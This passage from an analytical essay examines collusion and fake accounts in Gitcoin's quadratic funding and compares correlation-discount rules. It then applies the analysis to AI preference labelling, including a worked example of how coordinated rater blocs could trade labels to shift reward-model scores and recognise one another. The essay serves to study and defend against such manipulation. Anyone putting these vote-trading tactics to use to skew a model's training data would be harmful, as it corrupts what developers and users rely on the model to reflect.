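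A proper baseline would take all of this into account by shuffling the real donations. A computer picks two donations at random, say Ana's to project X and Ben's to project Y, and swaps the recipients, so Ana now backs Y and Ben backs X. It skips swaps that would duplicate an existing donation and leaves owners' donations to their own projects alone. After many thousands of swaps, who backs whom is random, but every donor still supports as many projects as before and every project has as many donors. The researcher measures reciprocity in the shuffled records, repeats the process perhaps a thousand times, and checks whether the real figure falls outside the range of shuffled results. If the real slope were 0.20 and the shuffled slopes averaged 0.05, chance would account for about a quarter of the real slope.

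Vitalik Buterin, who founded the Ethereum blockchain and helped to design quadratic funding, compared the donors of different projects in an earlier round, round 3, which had 80 projects and 477 donors. *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (Buterin 2019) reports that nearly all projects were slightly positively correlated, so people who backed one were somewhat more likely to back almost any other. He found too little "internal tribal structure" to identify rival camps. In such a community, many owners could end up backing each other without belonging to any faction.

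### Friends, colleagues and colluders

More reciprocity than in the shuffled data would show that owners didn't choose at random, but not whether they had a deal, were friends or used each other's software. A stricter shuffle that swapped donations only within a category would control for some shared interests, but not for friendship.

Project owners who have never heard of each other can still count as reciprocal backers. During round 7, Gitcoin introduced a feature that let anyone copy another donor's whole portfolio of donations. Two owners who copied a list that included both of their projects would each have donated to the other's project.

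Donors can also coordinate openly. In round 6, a fund for work on EIP-1559, a proposal to reform Ethereum's transaction fees, raised about $20,000 from relatively few people, including about $2,400 from Buterin. It at first drew only about $4,000 in subsidy. A social media campaign then brought in many small donors and raised the subsidy to $35,578, a fifth of all the matching money in the round. In *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, Buterin (2020) treats this as the formula working as intended and as a credible signal of what the community wanted. But the campaigners acted together for a shared purpose, and other projects received less as a result.

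Lessa Bernardineli, Zargham and Emmett ran into this problem in *Colluding Communities or New Markets?* (2022), their analysis of round 8 for BlockScience, a research organisation that worked with Gitcoin. With a fixed pool, almost any community that mobilises its members gains at the expense of others, and so colludes by Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl's definition. The analysts therefore preferred a definition that involved secrecy and an intention to cheat, but donation records contain no direct evidence of either.

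They drew a network linking each donor to the projects that donor had backed, and used an algorithm to divide it into five communities, a number they chose as a convenient starting point. They then examined the communities around three projects. The community around cadCAD, the simulation software they used for the analysis, had a tight cluster of related projects with links to many others. The community around a project called MetaGame had many connections but no dense cluster. They knew both communities first-hand and judged them to be organic.

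The third community, around DAppChaser, had 966 donors and 85 projects, and its donors had few connections to the rest of Gitcoin. Large numbers of donors who support one project and little else can be a sign of fraud, but they can also be newcomers. In one case the newcomers were from China, and Gitcoin had set up a separate pool in that round to attract projects from East Asia. Lessa Bernardineli and colleagues warned that an aggressive algorithm would drive such people away, and recommended that humans make the final decision.

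The pattern the analysts treated as suspicious is nearly the opposite of the one reciprocal backing would create. Owners who support each other's projects form a tight cluster, like the one around cadCAD. The analysts could recognise that cluster as innocent because they knew the community, but an outsider would have had only its density to judge by.

Jiajia, Lessa Bernardineli and Emmett (2022), in *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding*, proposed looking for groups that are unusually good at attracting subsidy. Their measure, the optimality gap, is the largest subsidy a group could have drawn by rearranging its donations, minus the subsidy it actually drew. They expected colluders to have a small gap because colluders plan their donations. But honest donors who copy the same portfolio may have a small gap too, since Pasquini proves that donors draw the most subsidy as a group when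 they all divide their money in the same proportions.

How reciprocity responds to changes in the reward would be better evidence of motive. When k rises, people who trade donations for subsidy have a reason to stop supporting each other, while friends do not. Since k was several times higher in round 8 than in round 7, a sharp fall in reciprocity between the two rounds would have supported the strategic reading, if it persisted after accounting for the many new donors. Pasquini reports only one overall slope, not a separate one for each round.

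Some evidence suggests that donors in general respond to k. Within a given project in round 7, donations were about 4.80 DAI instead of an expected 6.25 when k was 10 higher. However, k rose throughout the round, so the difference may reflect less generous donors giving later. Donations didn't increase when the sponsors enlarged the pools, but this was a weak test because it barely changed k.

### Bribes and fake accounts

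Gitcoin's observers found clearer cases of other misconduct than of reciprocal backing. Buterin's review of round 6 reports "an unprecedented amount of attempted collusion and other forms of fraud". His examples are an open offer of a bribe, an impersonation, and many donations whose funds clearly came from a single address. He asked how much of this Gitcoin could prevent automatically, and argued that quadratic funding would not be a very good mechanism if it needed expensive judgement in every case. Jiajia and colleagues report that users submitted around 35 reports of suspected collusion in round 8, but don't say how many proved correct.

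Fake (Sybil) accounts were easier to count. The incentive to create them was strong because in round 3 the first dollar from a new donor drew more than $100 in subsidy for some projects, while anything a donor gave above $100 drew almost none. In later rounds, Gitcoin asked reviewers to judge random samples of accounts, then used their verdicts to estimate the share of fake accounts and to train a model that flagged others. Gitcoin ignored donations from flagged accounts when it divided the subsidy pool.

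Lessa Bernardineli's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (2021) put the share of Sybil accounts at 6.4 per cent. Later estimates were higher, as the table shows. The table draws on the same author's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (2021) and *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 13* (2022), and on Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* and *GR15 Fraud Report*.

| Round | Estimated share of Sybil accounts | 95% confidence interval | Accounts flagged |
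|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 3.6–9.3% | 853 (5.3%) |
| 12 | 16.4% | 14.5–18.3% | 8,100 (27.9%) |
| 13 | 14.1% | 12.8–15.4% | 2,071 (11.9%) |
| 14 | 22.1% | 19.1–25.1% | 16,073 (35.8%) |
| 15 | No estimate | – | 9,176 (23.1%) |

These estimates depend on the reviewers' opinions, since nobody had a list of confirmed fakes. The figure for round 12 rises to 26.3 per cent if it includes accounts that Gitcoin had already excluded from matching. In round 14, Gitcoin flagged about 6,000 more accounts than it estimated were fake, so many genuine donors probably lost their influence on the matching pool. Gitcoin attributed this partly to a cut in human reviewing, from 12,000 evaluations in round 13 to 3,000 in round 14.

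A high share of Sybil accounts doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. Lessa Bernardineli calculated that Sybil accounts in round 11 diverted only about $5,800 from a pool of $950,000. Many of the Sybil accounts in round 14 belonged to people who hoped that the projects would later reward donors with free tokens. These people weren't trying to steal from the pool, but Gitcoin points out that their effect on it was the same.

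In round 15 Gitcoin found what it called a "Sybil ring" of 33 projects with $250,000 in matching. This is the closest case to a documented ring of projects, but the name implies fake accounts, and Gitcoin doesn't say how many people were behind it or whether they donated to each other. Gitcoin also had no settled rule on real people trading favours. After round 14, its fraud team was still asking for a clear definition of "quid pro quo". Its examples were two projects that had offered donors digital badges or a special role in an online chat group.

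### Gitcoin since 2022

Nobody seems to have repeated Pasquini's measurement on later rounds, and Gitcoin has changed a lot since then. By July 2023, members of its forum were discussing the details of the fraud team's dissolution. Gitcoin had also moved its rounds to a decentralised system. A staff member admitted that fraud was harder to detect there because the old platform had supplied more data. Outside organisations could run their own rounds on Gitcoin's software, and Miller and colleagues note that the managers of these rounds need not be Gitcoin employees.

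Gitcoin then stopped relying on quadratic funding alone. *GG24 Domains and Gitcoin Matching Pre-Ratification*, by Mathildadv.eth, describes a move to several allocation methods that began with a pilot in round 23. In September 2025, forum members were still discussing a partnership to use quadratic funding for open-source software in round 24. Gitcoin also closed its business unit, Grants Lab, though The Defiant's *gitcoin to shut down grants lab* quotes Gitcoin's founder, Kevin Owocki, as saying the grants programme would continue with a leaner team.

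A proposal for 2026 would replace frequent rounds with one programme a year, in which organisers select the projects and pay them as they reach agreed milestones. In a June 2026 post, Gitcoin (2026) reported distributing over $60 million through its grants. The post, which its author calls a personal view, refers to "our early QF era" and suggests using Gitcoin's tools, including quadratic funding, to help communities cope with the effects of AI.

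## Funding rules that discount coordinated support

Pasquini found that about a fifth of the donations Gitcoin's project teams made to other projects came back to them, but we can't tell from the records which were part of a deal. A funding rule can work without that information by applying a correlation discount, which gives less weight to support from people who tend to back the same things, whatever their reasons. Gitcoin has used two rules of this kind, and they treat rings, fake accounts and honest donors quite differently.

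### Discounting pairs of donors

Under the plain formula, each pair of donors to a project adds twice the square root of the product of their two donations. Buterin's post *Pairwise coordination subsidies* starts from a weakness in this sum. Two people who put enough money into a fake project can take nearly the whole matching pool, because their pair's claim on it grows in step with their donations. His remedy is to multiply each pair's contribution to the subsidy by a weight:

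M / (M + T)

The organisers choose M. T measures how much the two donors give to the same projects. It is the square root of the product of their donations to each project, summed across all projects.

Suppose M is 25. If two strangers each give 1 to the same project and share no others, their T is 1 and their weight is 25/26, so the project's subsidy is 1.92 instead of 2. If two owners each split 100 evenly between their two projects, their T is 50 + 50 = 100 and their weight is 0.2, so each project's subsidy falls from 100 to 20. If they split 1,000 each, the subsidy per project rises only to about 24, compared with 1,000 under the plain formula. Two donors can never draw more than 2M in total, however much they give, and a group of n donors can never draw more than n(n − 1)M.

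Organisers can also search for the value of M at which the total subsidy equals the money available, instead of dividing by k. A lower M reduces every pair's subsidy.

The limit still grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so the rule restrains rich pairs better than large groups. It also cuts the subsidy less for fake accounts than for real rings. Suppose a ring has 25 members with 100 each, and every member gives 4 to each of 25 projects. T for each pair is again 100, and the subsidy per project falls from 2,400 to 480. If one owner instead opens 25 accounts and gives 4 from each to her own project, any two accounts share only one project. T is then 4, the weight is 25/29, and the project receives 2,069, over four times as much as each project in the ring. Buterin suggested a lower M for accounts with weaker proof of identity, and wrote in the discussion that all such schemes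 need some form of identity check.

Colluders who never back the same project escape the discount. One reader pointed out that two conspirators could each campaign to persuade innocent people to support a fake project. Buterin agreed, and doubted that any rule could distinguish a project that benefits many people from one that many people have been tricked into thinking does.

Gitcoin's data scientist, Frank Chen, tested how much the discount mattered in round 7 by comparing the official results, which included it, with those of the plain formula. According to the summary posted under *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, the plain formula would usually have paid projects slightly more, by up to about $100. The largest differences affected about 15 of the 99 subsidized technology projects. In percentage terms, the results changed most for projects with large average donations, and hardly at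 all for those whose average was below about 50.

We would expect this from the formula, since T depends on how much money two donors have in common and most donations in that round were small. The comparison doesn't show how much collusion the rule prevented, because owners who knew about the limit had less reason to collude. Gitcoin was considering dropping the discount, at least from its website, because comparing every donor with every other was too slow for live estimates.

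*A Proposal to Improve Pairwise Coordination Subsidies* would discount donors for how similarly they divide their money, instead of for the amount they give in common. A pair who divide their money in identical proportions would attract no subsidy, even if they gave only a dollar each. Buterin pointed out that donors could reduce the discount by giving more to their own projects. Suppose Ana and Ben each give 1 to a common project and 1 to a project of their own. Their weight under the proposal is 0.5. If Ana raises the donation to her own project to 99, their weight rises to 0.93, even though the extra money goes back to her. The proposal's author replied that the trick would tie up a lot of money for little gain, and that organisers could ignore projects with a single donor. An accomplice could get round that rule by giving one dollar to Ana's project. The trick fails under Buterin's own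 rule, because donating elsewhere never reduces T.

### Why friends' projects get too much

Miller and colleagues proved that a single donor who also values another donor's benefit is enough to raise a project's funding above the amount that maximizes total benefit minus cost. This gives a reason to discount even innocent coordination.

The proof is based on the point at which each donor stops giving. Under the plain formula, the first donor stops when an extra dollar of funding is worth √c₁ / (√c₁ + √c₂ + …) to her, and the same holds for the other donors, each with their own donation in the numerator. These fractions add up to 1, so if donors think only of themselves, the last dollar of funding produces exactly a dollar of benefit, which is the right stopping point. If they also care about each other, the sum counts some of the benefit more than once. The last dollar then produces less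 than a dollar of real benefit, so the project has received too much.

For example, suppose a project has F dollars of funding, and an extra dollar is worth 50/F dollars to each of two people. The right amount of funding is $100, because an extra dollar is then worth 50 cents to each of them, or one dollar in total. If each also counts half of the other's benefit, an extra dollar seems worth 75/F dollars to each, and they keep giving until funding reaches $150. The last dollar then brings them only 67 cents of benefit in total. With 25 donors who each count a tenth of everyone else's benefit, the same calculation gives 3.4 times the right amount.

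None of these people made a deal, but when the matching pool is fixed, their extra subsidy comes from other projects. Miller and colleagues imagine two projects. The first helps two people and the second helps only one, with the same benefit to each person. Everyone else gains nothing from either project but donates to the second because they care about the person it helps. As the number of these friends grows, the second project's share of the pool approaches 100 per cent.

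Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, conclude that natural and planned coordination are mathematically the same. Both do distort funding in the same way, but friends may still deserve some subsidy. Without one, the two friends in the example would stop giving when funding reached 75, which is too little. The right discount would leave them part of the subsidy, while a project that exists only to collect it should get none.

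### Support from different groups

Connection-oriented quadratic funding, which Gitcoin calls COCM or cluster matching, replaces pairs of people with pairs of groups. To calculate a project's subsidy, the algorithm takes two groups and leaves out anyone who belongs to both. It then adds up the remaining members' donations to the project within each group, multiplying each donation by the strength of the donor's membership in that group. Each donor's membership strengths add up to 1 across all groups. The algorithm multiplies the two sums, takes the square root and adds the result to the subsidy. It does this for every pair of groups, counting each pair twice. If every person forms a separate group, the result is the plain quadratic funding formula.

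A company could use its departments as the groups, and a city could use its neighbourhoods. Gitcoin knew much less about its donors. Miller and colleagues describe an attempt to use public blockchain records of event attendance and membership of organisations, but only about 20 per cent of donors had any such records.

Another approach, which Gitcoin introduced in round 18, was to group donors who had backed exactly the same projects. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* gives the example of four employees whose company tells them to donate to a project that benefits the company. If each gives 1, the plain formula adds a subsidy of 12. Cluster matching puts all four donations under one square root, as if one person had given 4, and adds nothing. But Miller and colleagues found that colluders could defeat this grouping by each making small donations to a different set of other projects,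 so that no two of them had backed exactly the same projects.

The chosen rule treats each project's donors as a group. A donor belongs to the group of every project she backs, and the strength of her membership is the share of her donations that went to that project. Suppose Ana gives 10 to project P and 10 to project X, while Ben gives 10 to P and 10 to project Y. Ana's membership of X and Ben's membership of Y then each have a strength of one half. For P, the groups X and Y each contribute 10 × ½ = 5. The square root of 5 × 5 is 5, and counting the pair in both orders (X with Y and Y with X) gives a subsidy of 10, compared with 20 under the plain formula.

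If two donors back only projects A and B, each belongs to both groups. The algorithm therefore leaves them out when it compares A with B, and neither project gets any subsidy. Two owners who back only each other are in the same position. A complete ring of any size gets no subsidy either, because every member belongs to every group.

The table compares subsidies under the three rules, with M set to 25 for the pairwise rule. It shows the amounts before organisers adjust them to fit the pool, so they are best compared within a column.

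| Who backs the project | Plain formula | Pairwise rule | Connection-oriented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two owners, each giving 50 to both of their projects | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| A ring of 25, each giving 4 to every member's project | 2,400 | 480 | 0 |
| 25 fake accounts, each giving 4 to this project only | 2,400 | 2,069 | 0 |
| 25 strangers, each giving 4 to this project only | 2,400 | 2,069 | 0 |
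| 25 strangers, each also giving 4 to a different second project | 2,400 | 2,069 | 1,200 |

The algorithm does not count donors who back only one project because it has no other group to place them in. It therefore treats honest newcomers the same as fake accounts.

Colluders can still disguise themselves, though the membership strengths make it harder. Suppose two owners with 100 each give 45 to each of their two projects and 10 to a different outside project. Each of their own projects then draws a subsidy of 9, compared with 90 under the plain formula. But if each owner instead gives 1 to each of ten outside projects that the other doesn't fund, there are 100 pairs of outside groups that separate them. Each pair adds 0.9, which brings the subsidy for each of their own projects back to 90. Honest donors who give widely receive the same boost, so the two owners' share of a fixed pool would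 grow less than these figures suggest.

These figures follow from the published algorithm. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* describes a later upgrade that also accounts for indirect connections between donors and projects, and reports that the upgrade resisted Sybil accounts much better in experiments.

Miller and colleagues had begun with a stricter design, which guaranteed that when all the members of a group gave more, the subsidy grew no faster than the square root of the increase. It did this by taking an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor had a connection to the other group in the comparison. At Gitcoin the groups overlapped so much that the extra square root often applied to every donation. Projects ended up with nearly equal funding. Staff, organisers and project owners worried that good projects no longer stood out, and the second design dropped the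 guarantee.

### Results at Gitcoin

Organisers of rounds on Gitcoin could choose the plain formula, the connection-oriented rule or a blend of the two. Miller and colleagues count 38 rounds from late 2023 onwards, of which 32 used the new rule or a blend. Those 32 rounds distributed around $4 million of the total of about $4.5 million. The paper's abstract gives an adoption rate of 89 per cent, which fits the share of money rather than the share of rounds (84 per cent). Gitcoin's partner Giveth was still using the rule in October 2025, according to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025).

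Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six complained that the plain formula favoured the most popular projects too strongly, and many called it a "popularity contest". All eight thought the new rule divided the money better, and five said it gave a clearer signal of what would benefit the community. The interviews are useful evidence that organisers liked the results, but they can't show that better projects got the money. The sample was small, and one of the paper's authors had worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the rule.

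The rule can move a lot of money. *[GG22 Retrospective]* compares both calculations for a round with 17 projects and $25,000 in matching funds. Giveth, which was also a project in that round, received $2,078 instead of the $4,110 it would have received under the plain formula, because many of its donors had backed nothing else. Open Source Observer, whose donors had more varied connections, received $2,447 instead of $872.

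Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 agents in five groups of five. They varied how much the agents cared about others, whether the agents cared only about their own group, and how closely members of a group agreed on a project's value. For each setting, they ran 50 trials and calculated how much each agent would donate once no agent wanted to change its donation. The new rule came closer to the greatest possible total benefit than the plain formula or ordinary donations, even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom.

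These results support the rule as a remedy for mutual concern, but they provide little evidence about reciprocal backing. The simulation had one project and an unlimited pool, so no agent could trade donations with the owner of another project. It also fixed the groups in advance, whereas donors at Gitcoin create and can change the groups through their donations.

### Penalising honest agreement

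One of the eight organisers raised the main objection to the rule, which is that people who watch projects deliver over several rounds and independently reach the same conclusion look like a coordinated group and lose influence. In the earlier example, Ana backed P and X while Ben backed P and Y, and P received a subsidy of 10. If Ana comes to like Y too and donates to it, no pair of groups separates her from Ben any longer, and P's subsidy falls to zero even though neither has withdrawn support.

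Readers of Buterin's post had already raised a similar objection to the pairwise rule, citing people who always support climate projects. Buterin conceded that his rule discriminates against genuinely strong preferences more than the plain formula does. But he argued that close-knit groups already have ways to fund what they want, such as social pressure, so they need the subsidy less. Projects that appeal to people who normally disagree could still do well.

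This reply works for friends or colleagues but is much weaker for strangers who happen to agree, because they have no social ties through which to organise payment. Miller and colleagues attribute the problem to how Gitcoin chose its groups. With outside information, such as which department people work in, Gitcoin could treat two strangers' support for the same projects as coming from different groups. This would answer the objection, but Gitcoin had abandoned the approach for lack of data.

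Project owners also complained that the results no longer followed the visible support. In round 20, the project WalletX had the most donors in its category (689) and raised the most money, but came second in matching funds. Joel Miller, one of the rule's inventors, explained on Gitcoin's forum that people who donate to only one project have less influence, so recruiting newcomers may have helped WalletX less than it expected. In round 24, the software project Recon ranked fifth by donations but 28th by subsidy. *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* explains that only nine of Recon's donations were eligible for matching, and that four of those came from people who had backed nothing else. Identity checks and the discount can both reduce a project's subsidy, and an owner who sees only the final figure can't easily tell their effects apart.

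Half of the organisers in the interviews worried that the rule gave people less reason to take part. Under the plain formula, small donations could draw large subsidies, which excited donors and encouraged owners to advertise. Under the new rule, another donation may not raise the subsidy at all. Two organisers saw a benefit in this change because it gave owners and donors a reason to look beyond a single project. Buterin and colleagues had foreseen this tension between building a community and deterring collusion.

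Some organisers therefore compromised. *gg21 ccn climate solutions retrospective* reports that the team running a climate round blended the two rules after earlier tests of cluster matching had flattened the results. It also describes clear patterns of mutual support among projects that had taken part in several rounds, which the team counts as a strength of its community. A discount strict enough to remove the reward for reciprocal backing would also have penalised that support.

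The rule weakens some simple attacks, but Miller and colleagues didn't design it mainly to prevent fraud. Gitcoin, however, said in its *GG19 Program Round Results* that it would stop excluding donors by undisclosed methods and rely on the new rule and its identity-checking system, Passport. In round 20, Passport classified 42 per cent of the participating wallets as very likely to be fake and excluded them from matching. These wallets accounted for 23 per cent of the money donated. Gitcoin also prohibited projects from offering rewards for donations.

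The same discount can apply to quadratic voting. If the credits people spend on an issue are treated as donations, the issue's vote total is the square root of the funding that the plain formula would give. Miller and colleagues propose replacing that funding with the connection-oriented amount before taking the square root. Two people who spend their credits on the same two issues would then lose the extra votes they gain from splitting their spending. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) suggests the approach for public decisions more generally, including decisions about AI alignment.

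## What carries over when the voters are raters

The quadratic funding formula gives a larger subsidy when the same sum comes from more people, and correlation discounts correct this weakness. Developers who pool preference labels pay no subsidy and usually take no square roots, so colluding raters may not have that weakness to exploit. Raters also differ from donors in most of the other conditions that make collusion easy or hard.

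| | Quadratic funding on Gitcoin | Preference labels in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a vote | The donor | The developer pays the rater, or a user clicks for free |
| What a colluder gains | Money for her project | A model that handles a topic her way |
| Whether partners can check on each other | Yes, from the donation records | Not easily |
| Whether they meet again | Yes, every few months | Sometimes, depending on how the developer recruits |
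| What influence depends on | Mostly the number of donors | Mostly the number of labels |
| How many voters there are | 1,234 and 4,953 donors in the two rounds of late 2020 | From a few dozen contractors to a product's whole user base |
| Who sees the ballots | Anyone who looks at the records | The developer |

A project owner who donates to someone else's project gives up money she could have kept. A paid rater earns the same fee whichever response she picks, so she loses no money by doing a favour. But she also gains less in return, because the owner gets a subsidy she can spend, while the rater gets a model that treats one topic as she would like. The rater makes extra money only if someone with a commercial interest pays her, such as a company that wants its model to climb the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

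Pool size also matters more for raters than for project owners. If 100 raters are about evenly divided between two responses, one rater switching sides moves the Bradley–Terry score gap by about 0.04. Among 10,000 raters, the same switch moves it by 0.0004. Two project owners can profit from a private deal even in a round with thousands of donors, although a high k keeps the profit small. A deal between two raters in a pool of thousands would barely change the scores, so raters need blocs to make a trade worthwhile.

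Fake accounts are less useful in the basic Bradley–Terry fit than in quadratic funding. Someone who can judge 200 comparisons in a day contributes 200 labels, whether she uses one account or ten. Extra accounts matter if the developer caps the labels per account, or gives each comparison to three raters and keeps the majority's choice. In the second case, anyone who runs two of the three accounts decides the result.

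When only the developer sees the ratings, deals between raters are harder to enforce, but also harder for outsiders to detect. Pasquini could measure reciprocal backing because Gitcoin's records showed who had given to whom. Outsiders have no such records for most AI training, so the fact that no ring of colluding raters has been documented is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Splitting costs and trading votes

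Under quadratic voting, each extra vote costs a person more than the last, so colluders can gain by splitting the votes they buy among themselves. Raters who all want the same result gain nothing by splitting a given number of labels, because ten labels from one rater take about as much work as one label from each of ten raters, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives them the same weight.

Vote trading doesn't depend on the price scale in this way. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2021) describes voters who acquire votes on issues where their preferences are strong and give votes away where they are weak. This requires only that there are several issues and that voters care about some more than others, so it also works in ordinary elections, as Hanson conceded in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*. Raters judge many topics and few people care equally about all of them, so raters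 in AI training can gain from trading too.

It does depend on raters being unable to move their labels to the topics they care about. A user who can rate as many conversations as she likes can put all her effort into her own topic. If she instead rates 50 conversations on a partner's topic while he rates 50 on hers, each topic gets as many labels as it would have without the trade. But a paid rater must label whatever appears on her screen, including topics that don't interest her, and her labels on those topics are useful to her only if she can trade them.

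### A trade among 100 raters

Suppose 100 raters each label one comparison on topic A and one on topic B. Twenty of them care only about topic A and all want the same answer to win. Another twenty care only about topic B and also agree on which answer should win. The other sixty have no part in any deal, and on each topic 30 per cent of them favour the same answer as the bloc that cares about it.

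Without a trade, the raters in the B bloc choose at random on topic A, so about half of them pick the A bloc's answer. That answer receives 20 + 10 + 18 = 48 labels out of 100 and loses. If the blocs agree to support each other, it receives 20 + 20 + 18 = 58 and wins. The same happens on topic B.

The Bradley–Terry score gap that best fits a share of 48 per cent is ln(48/52), or about −0.08, and for 58 per cent it is ln(58/42), or about +0.32. The trade therefore moves the bloc's answer from the lower score to the higher one on both topics. In the idealised version of training, this shift of 0.40 multiplies the odds that the model gives the bloc's answer by about 1.5, or by 2.2 if the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point is half as strong. If the developer first reduces each comparison to the majority's choice, the trade has an even larger effect, because it turns a single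 label against the bloc into a single label for it.

If the other raters' opinions stay the same, a trade reverses the result only when each bloc contains between 15 and 22 per cent of the raters. Smaller blocs lose even with their partners' help, and larger ones win without it. But small blocs still gain something from trading, because a Bradley–Terry fit has no threshold at 50 per cent. Two blocs of five raters would raise each answer's share from 34.5 to 37 per cent, which moves the score gap from −0.64 to −0.53.

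The example assumes the members of each bloc have no opinion on the other bloc's topic. If they leaned the same way as the other sixty, only 6 of the 20 partners would pick the bloc's answer without a deal, and that answer's share would start at 44 per cent. The trade would then add 14 points instead of 10, but most partners would have to label against their own view.

### Keeping the promise

In Pasquini's game, an owner who broke her promise netted 191 instead of 100, and this temptation is quadratic funding's main natural protection against deals. A rater with no opinion on topic B gains nothing by breaking her promise, because she has to label the comparison anyway and either answer takes the same effort.

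She has no reason to keep the promise either, so friendship or a sense of obligation would be enough to make her keep it, and even a slight fear of losing her job would make her break it. Suppose she loses a tenth as much by keeping the promise as she gains from her partners' help, perhaps because she mildly prefers the other answer. If her partners can see what she does and would exclude her for cheating, the deal holds as long as her discount factor is at least 0.1. The threshold for two project owners was 0.48 with an unlimited pool and 0.91 with k at 20.

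However, raters often can't see what their partners do. Secrecy is the usual remedy for vote trading, but *quadratic voting and collusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often cooperate anyway and keep promises that nobody can check. This argument is stronger for raters, since an indifferent rater has no temptation to break a promise.

The way developers assign work is a more serious obstacle. If topics A and B each account for 1 per cent of the comparisons, a rater who labels 500 comparisons will see about five on each topic. She has to recognise these and know which answer her partners want, although the responses will be different every time. A bloc could agree on a general rule, such as always preferring the answer that favours a certain political party, but it couldn't easily agree on subtle points. Raters recruited through platforms such as Mechanical Turk may also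 have no way to find partners.

A rater can photograph her screen to show what she chose, but she could still change her choice after taking the photo and before submitting it. *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, by Park and Rivest, illustrates complete secrecy with an election in which voters drop blocks of wax into a container for each candidate. Officials melt the wax before weighing it, so no one can identify the individual blocks. Training a reward model blends the raters' labels similarly. A bloc can see whether the finished model's answers have moved in its favour, but not which of its members helped.

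A developer that publishes its labels undoes this protection, even if it removes the raters' names. Suppose the published file still groups the labels by rater. Before starting work, a rater could agree with her partners on a pattern of choices for 20 comparisons that nobody in the deal cares about. There are about a million possible patterns, so her partners could probably identify her entry and read the rest of her labels.

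### Giving raters credits

A developer could let raters show how much they care by giving each one credits to spend under quadratic voting, using the fixed budgets that Georgescu and colleagues formalized. Suppose every rater in the earlier example has 100 credits for the two topics, and the developer weights each rater's label by the number of votes she buys. Members of the A bloc put all their credits into topic A and get ten votes each. The sixty other raters split their credits evenly and get about 7.1 votes each on each topic. The bloc's answer now wins with 52 per cent of the votes, without any deal.

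A trade still helps, because two people who split their credits between two topics get more votes in total. But the gain is smaller than with ordinary labels, as the table shows. In the last row, each rater has two labels of equal weight and can put both on one topic or one on each.

| How raters can vote | Bloc's share without a trade | Bloc's share with a trade | Score gap without a trade | Score gap with a trade |
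|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label on each topic | 48% | 58% | −0.08 | +0.32 |
| 100 credits under quadratic voting | 52% | 58% | +0.10 | +0.32 |
| Two labels to place freely | 58% | 58% | +0.32 | +0.32 |

Raters have less need for partners when they can more freely concentrate their votes on what matters to them, which Casella and Macé call trading votes with oneself. Their review found that markets for votes and trading between voters were typically inefficient, while rules that let each voter shift votes between decisions, including a modified form of quadratic voting, gave more encouraging results.

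Credits also bring back the temptation to cheat. A bloc member who honours the deal casts 7.1 votes on her own topic, but she could cast ten by breaking it. As in other two-person quadratic voting deals, the promise now lasts only if the discount factor is at least 0.41.

However, credits bring back the gain from splitting spending between people. If a rater has already spent 100 credits on topic A, another 25 would buy her only 1.2 more votes. A friend with no strong views can spend 25 credits on the same topic and get five votes. Fake accounts also become valuable if each comes with its own allowance, because their owner gains influence without the extra work that ordinary labeling would require.

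Park and Rivest show that quadratic voting also requires more secrecy, because organisers must hide the sizes of the votes as well as the voters' names. Suppose one vote costs a cent, the price is quadratic, and a vote-buyer tells two supporters of a candidate to spend exactly $42.13 each. If the organisers publish a list of the amounts, the buyer can check for two entries of $42.13. Repaying both supporters in full costs the buyer $84.26, half the $168.52 that one person would pay for the same number of votes. Raters could identify themselves to their partners in the same way, by spending an unusual number of credits.

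Even if nobody colludes, credits from a fixed budget show how a rater ranks her own concerns but not how much she cares compared with other people. A rater with a mild interest in topic A and none in topic B would spend all 100 credits on A, just as a rater with an intense interest in A would.

### Inclusive.AI

At least one project, Inclusive.AI, has used quadratic voting to ask the public how AI should behave. In May 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI said in the call, *democratic inputs to ai*, that the first experiments would not be binding. Nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One of the ten built Inclusive.AI, an online platform where people discuss a question about AI, first with a chatbot and then with each other, before they vote.

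*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the platform with 177 people. The first round had 102 participants from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States. Participants looked at images DALL·E had generated for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO" and discussed whether such images should follow stereotypes. They then divided voting tokens among four options: leave the model alone, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or let users add specific tags to their requests.

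The researchers randomly assigned participants to quadratic or ranked voting. They also varied how tokens were distributed. In some groups everyone had the same number, and in others a privileged fifth of the people held four fifths of the tokens. Quadratic voting considerably reduces the effect of that inequality. If the tokens are spread evenly within each class, a privileged voter has 16 times as many as an ordinary one but can cast only four times as many votes. The privileged fifth then controls half of the votes instead of 80 per cent.

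In the first round, the share of tokens people gave to using more information about the user was about 11 percentage points lower under quadratic voting than under ranked voting. Tracking preferences still received the largest average share under all four arrangements. The voting method had no significant effect in the second round. The groups were small, and the first-round effect was not significant when the analysis included an interaction between voting method and token distribution.

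Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but rated it slightly lower on civil liberties and participatory democracy. Sharma and colleagues favour combining it with equal tokens, but warn that it may give small groups more influence than their share of the population justifies.

*Aligning AI with Public Values*, by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, reports a second experiment, in which they asked 114 Americans how a model should interpret a video of a 2020 presidential debate. The most popular option was "more specific facts", both under quadratic voting and under a method that let people divide their tokens without the square root. Participants were generally satisfied with the process, but some doubted that developers would act on the vote.

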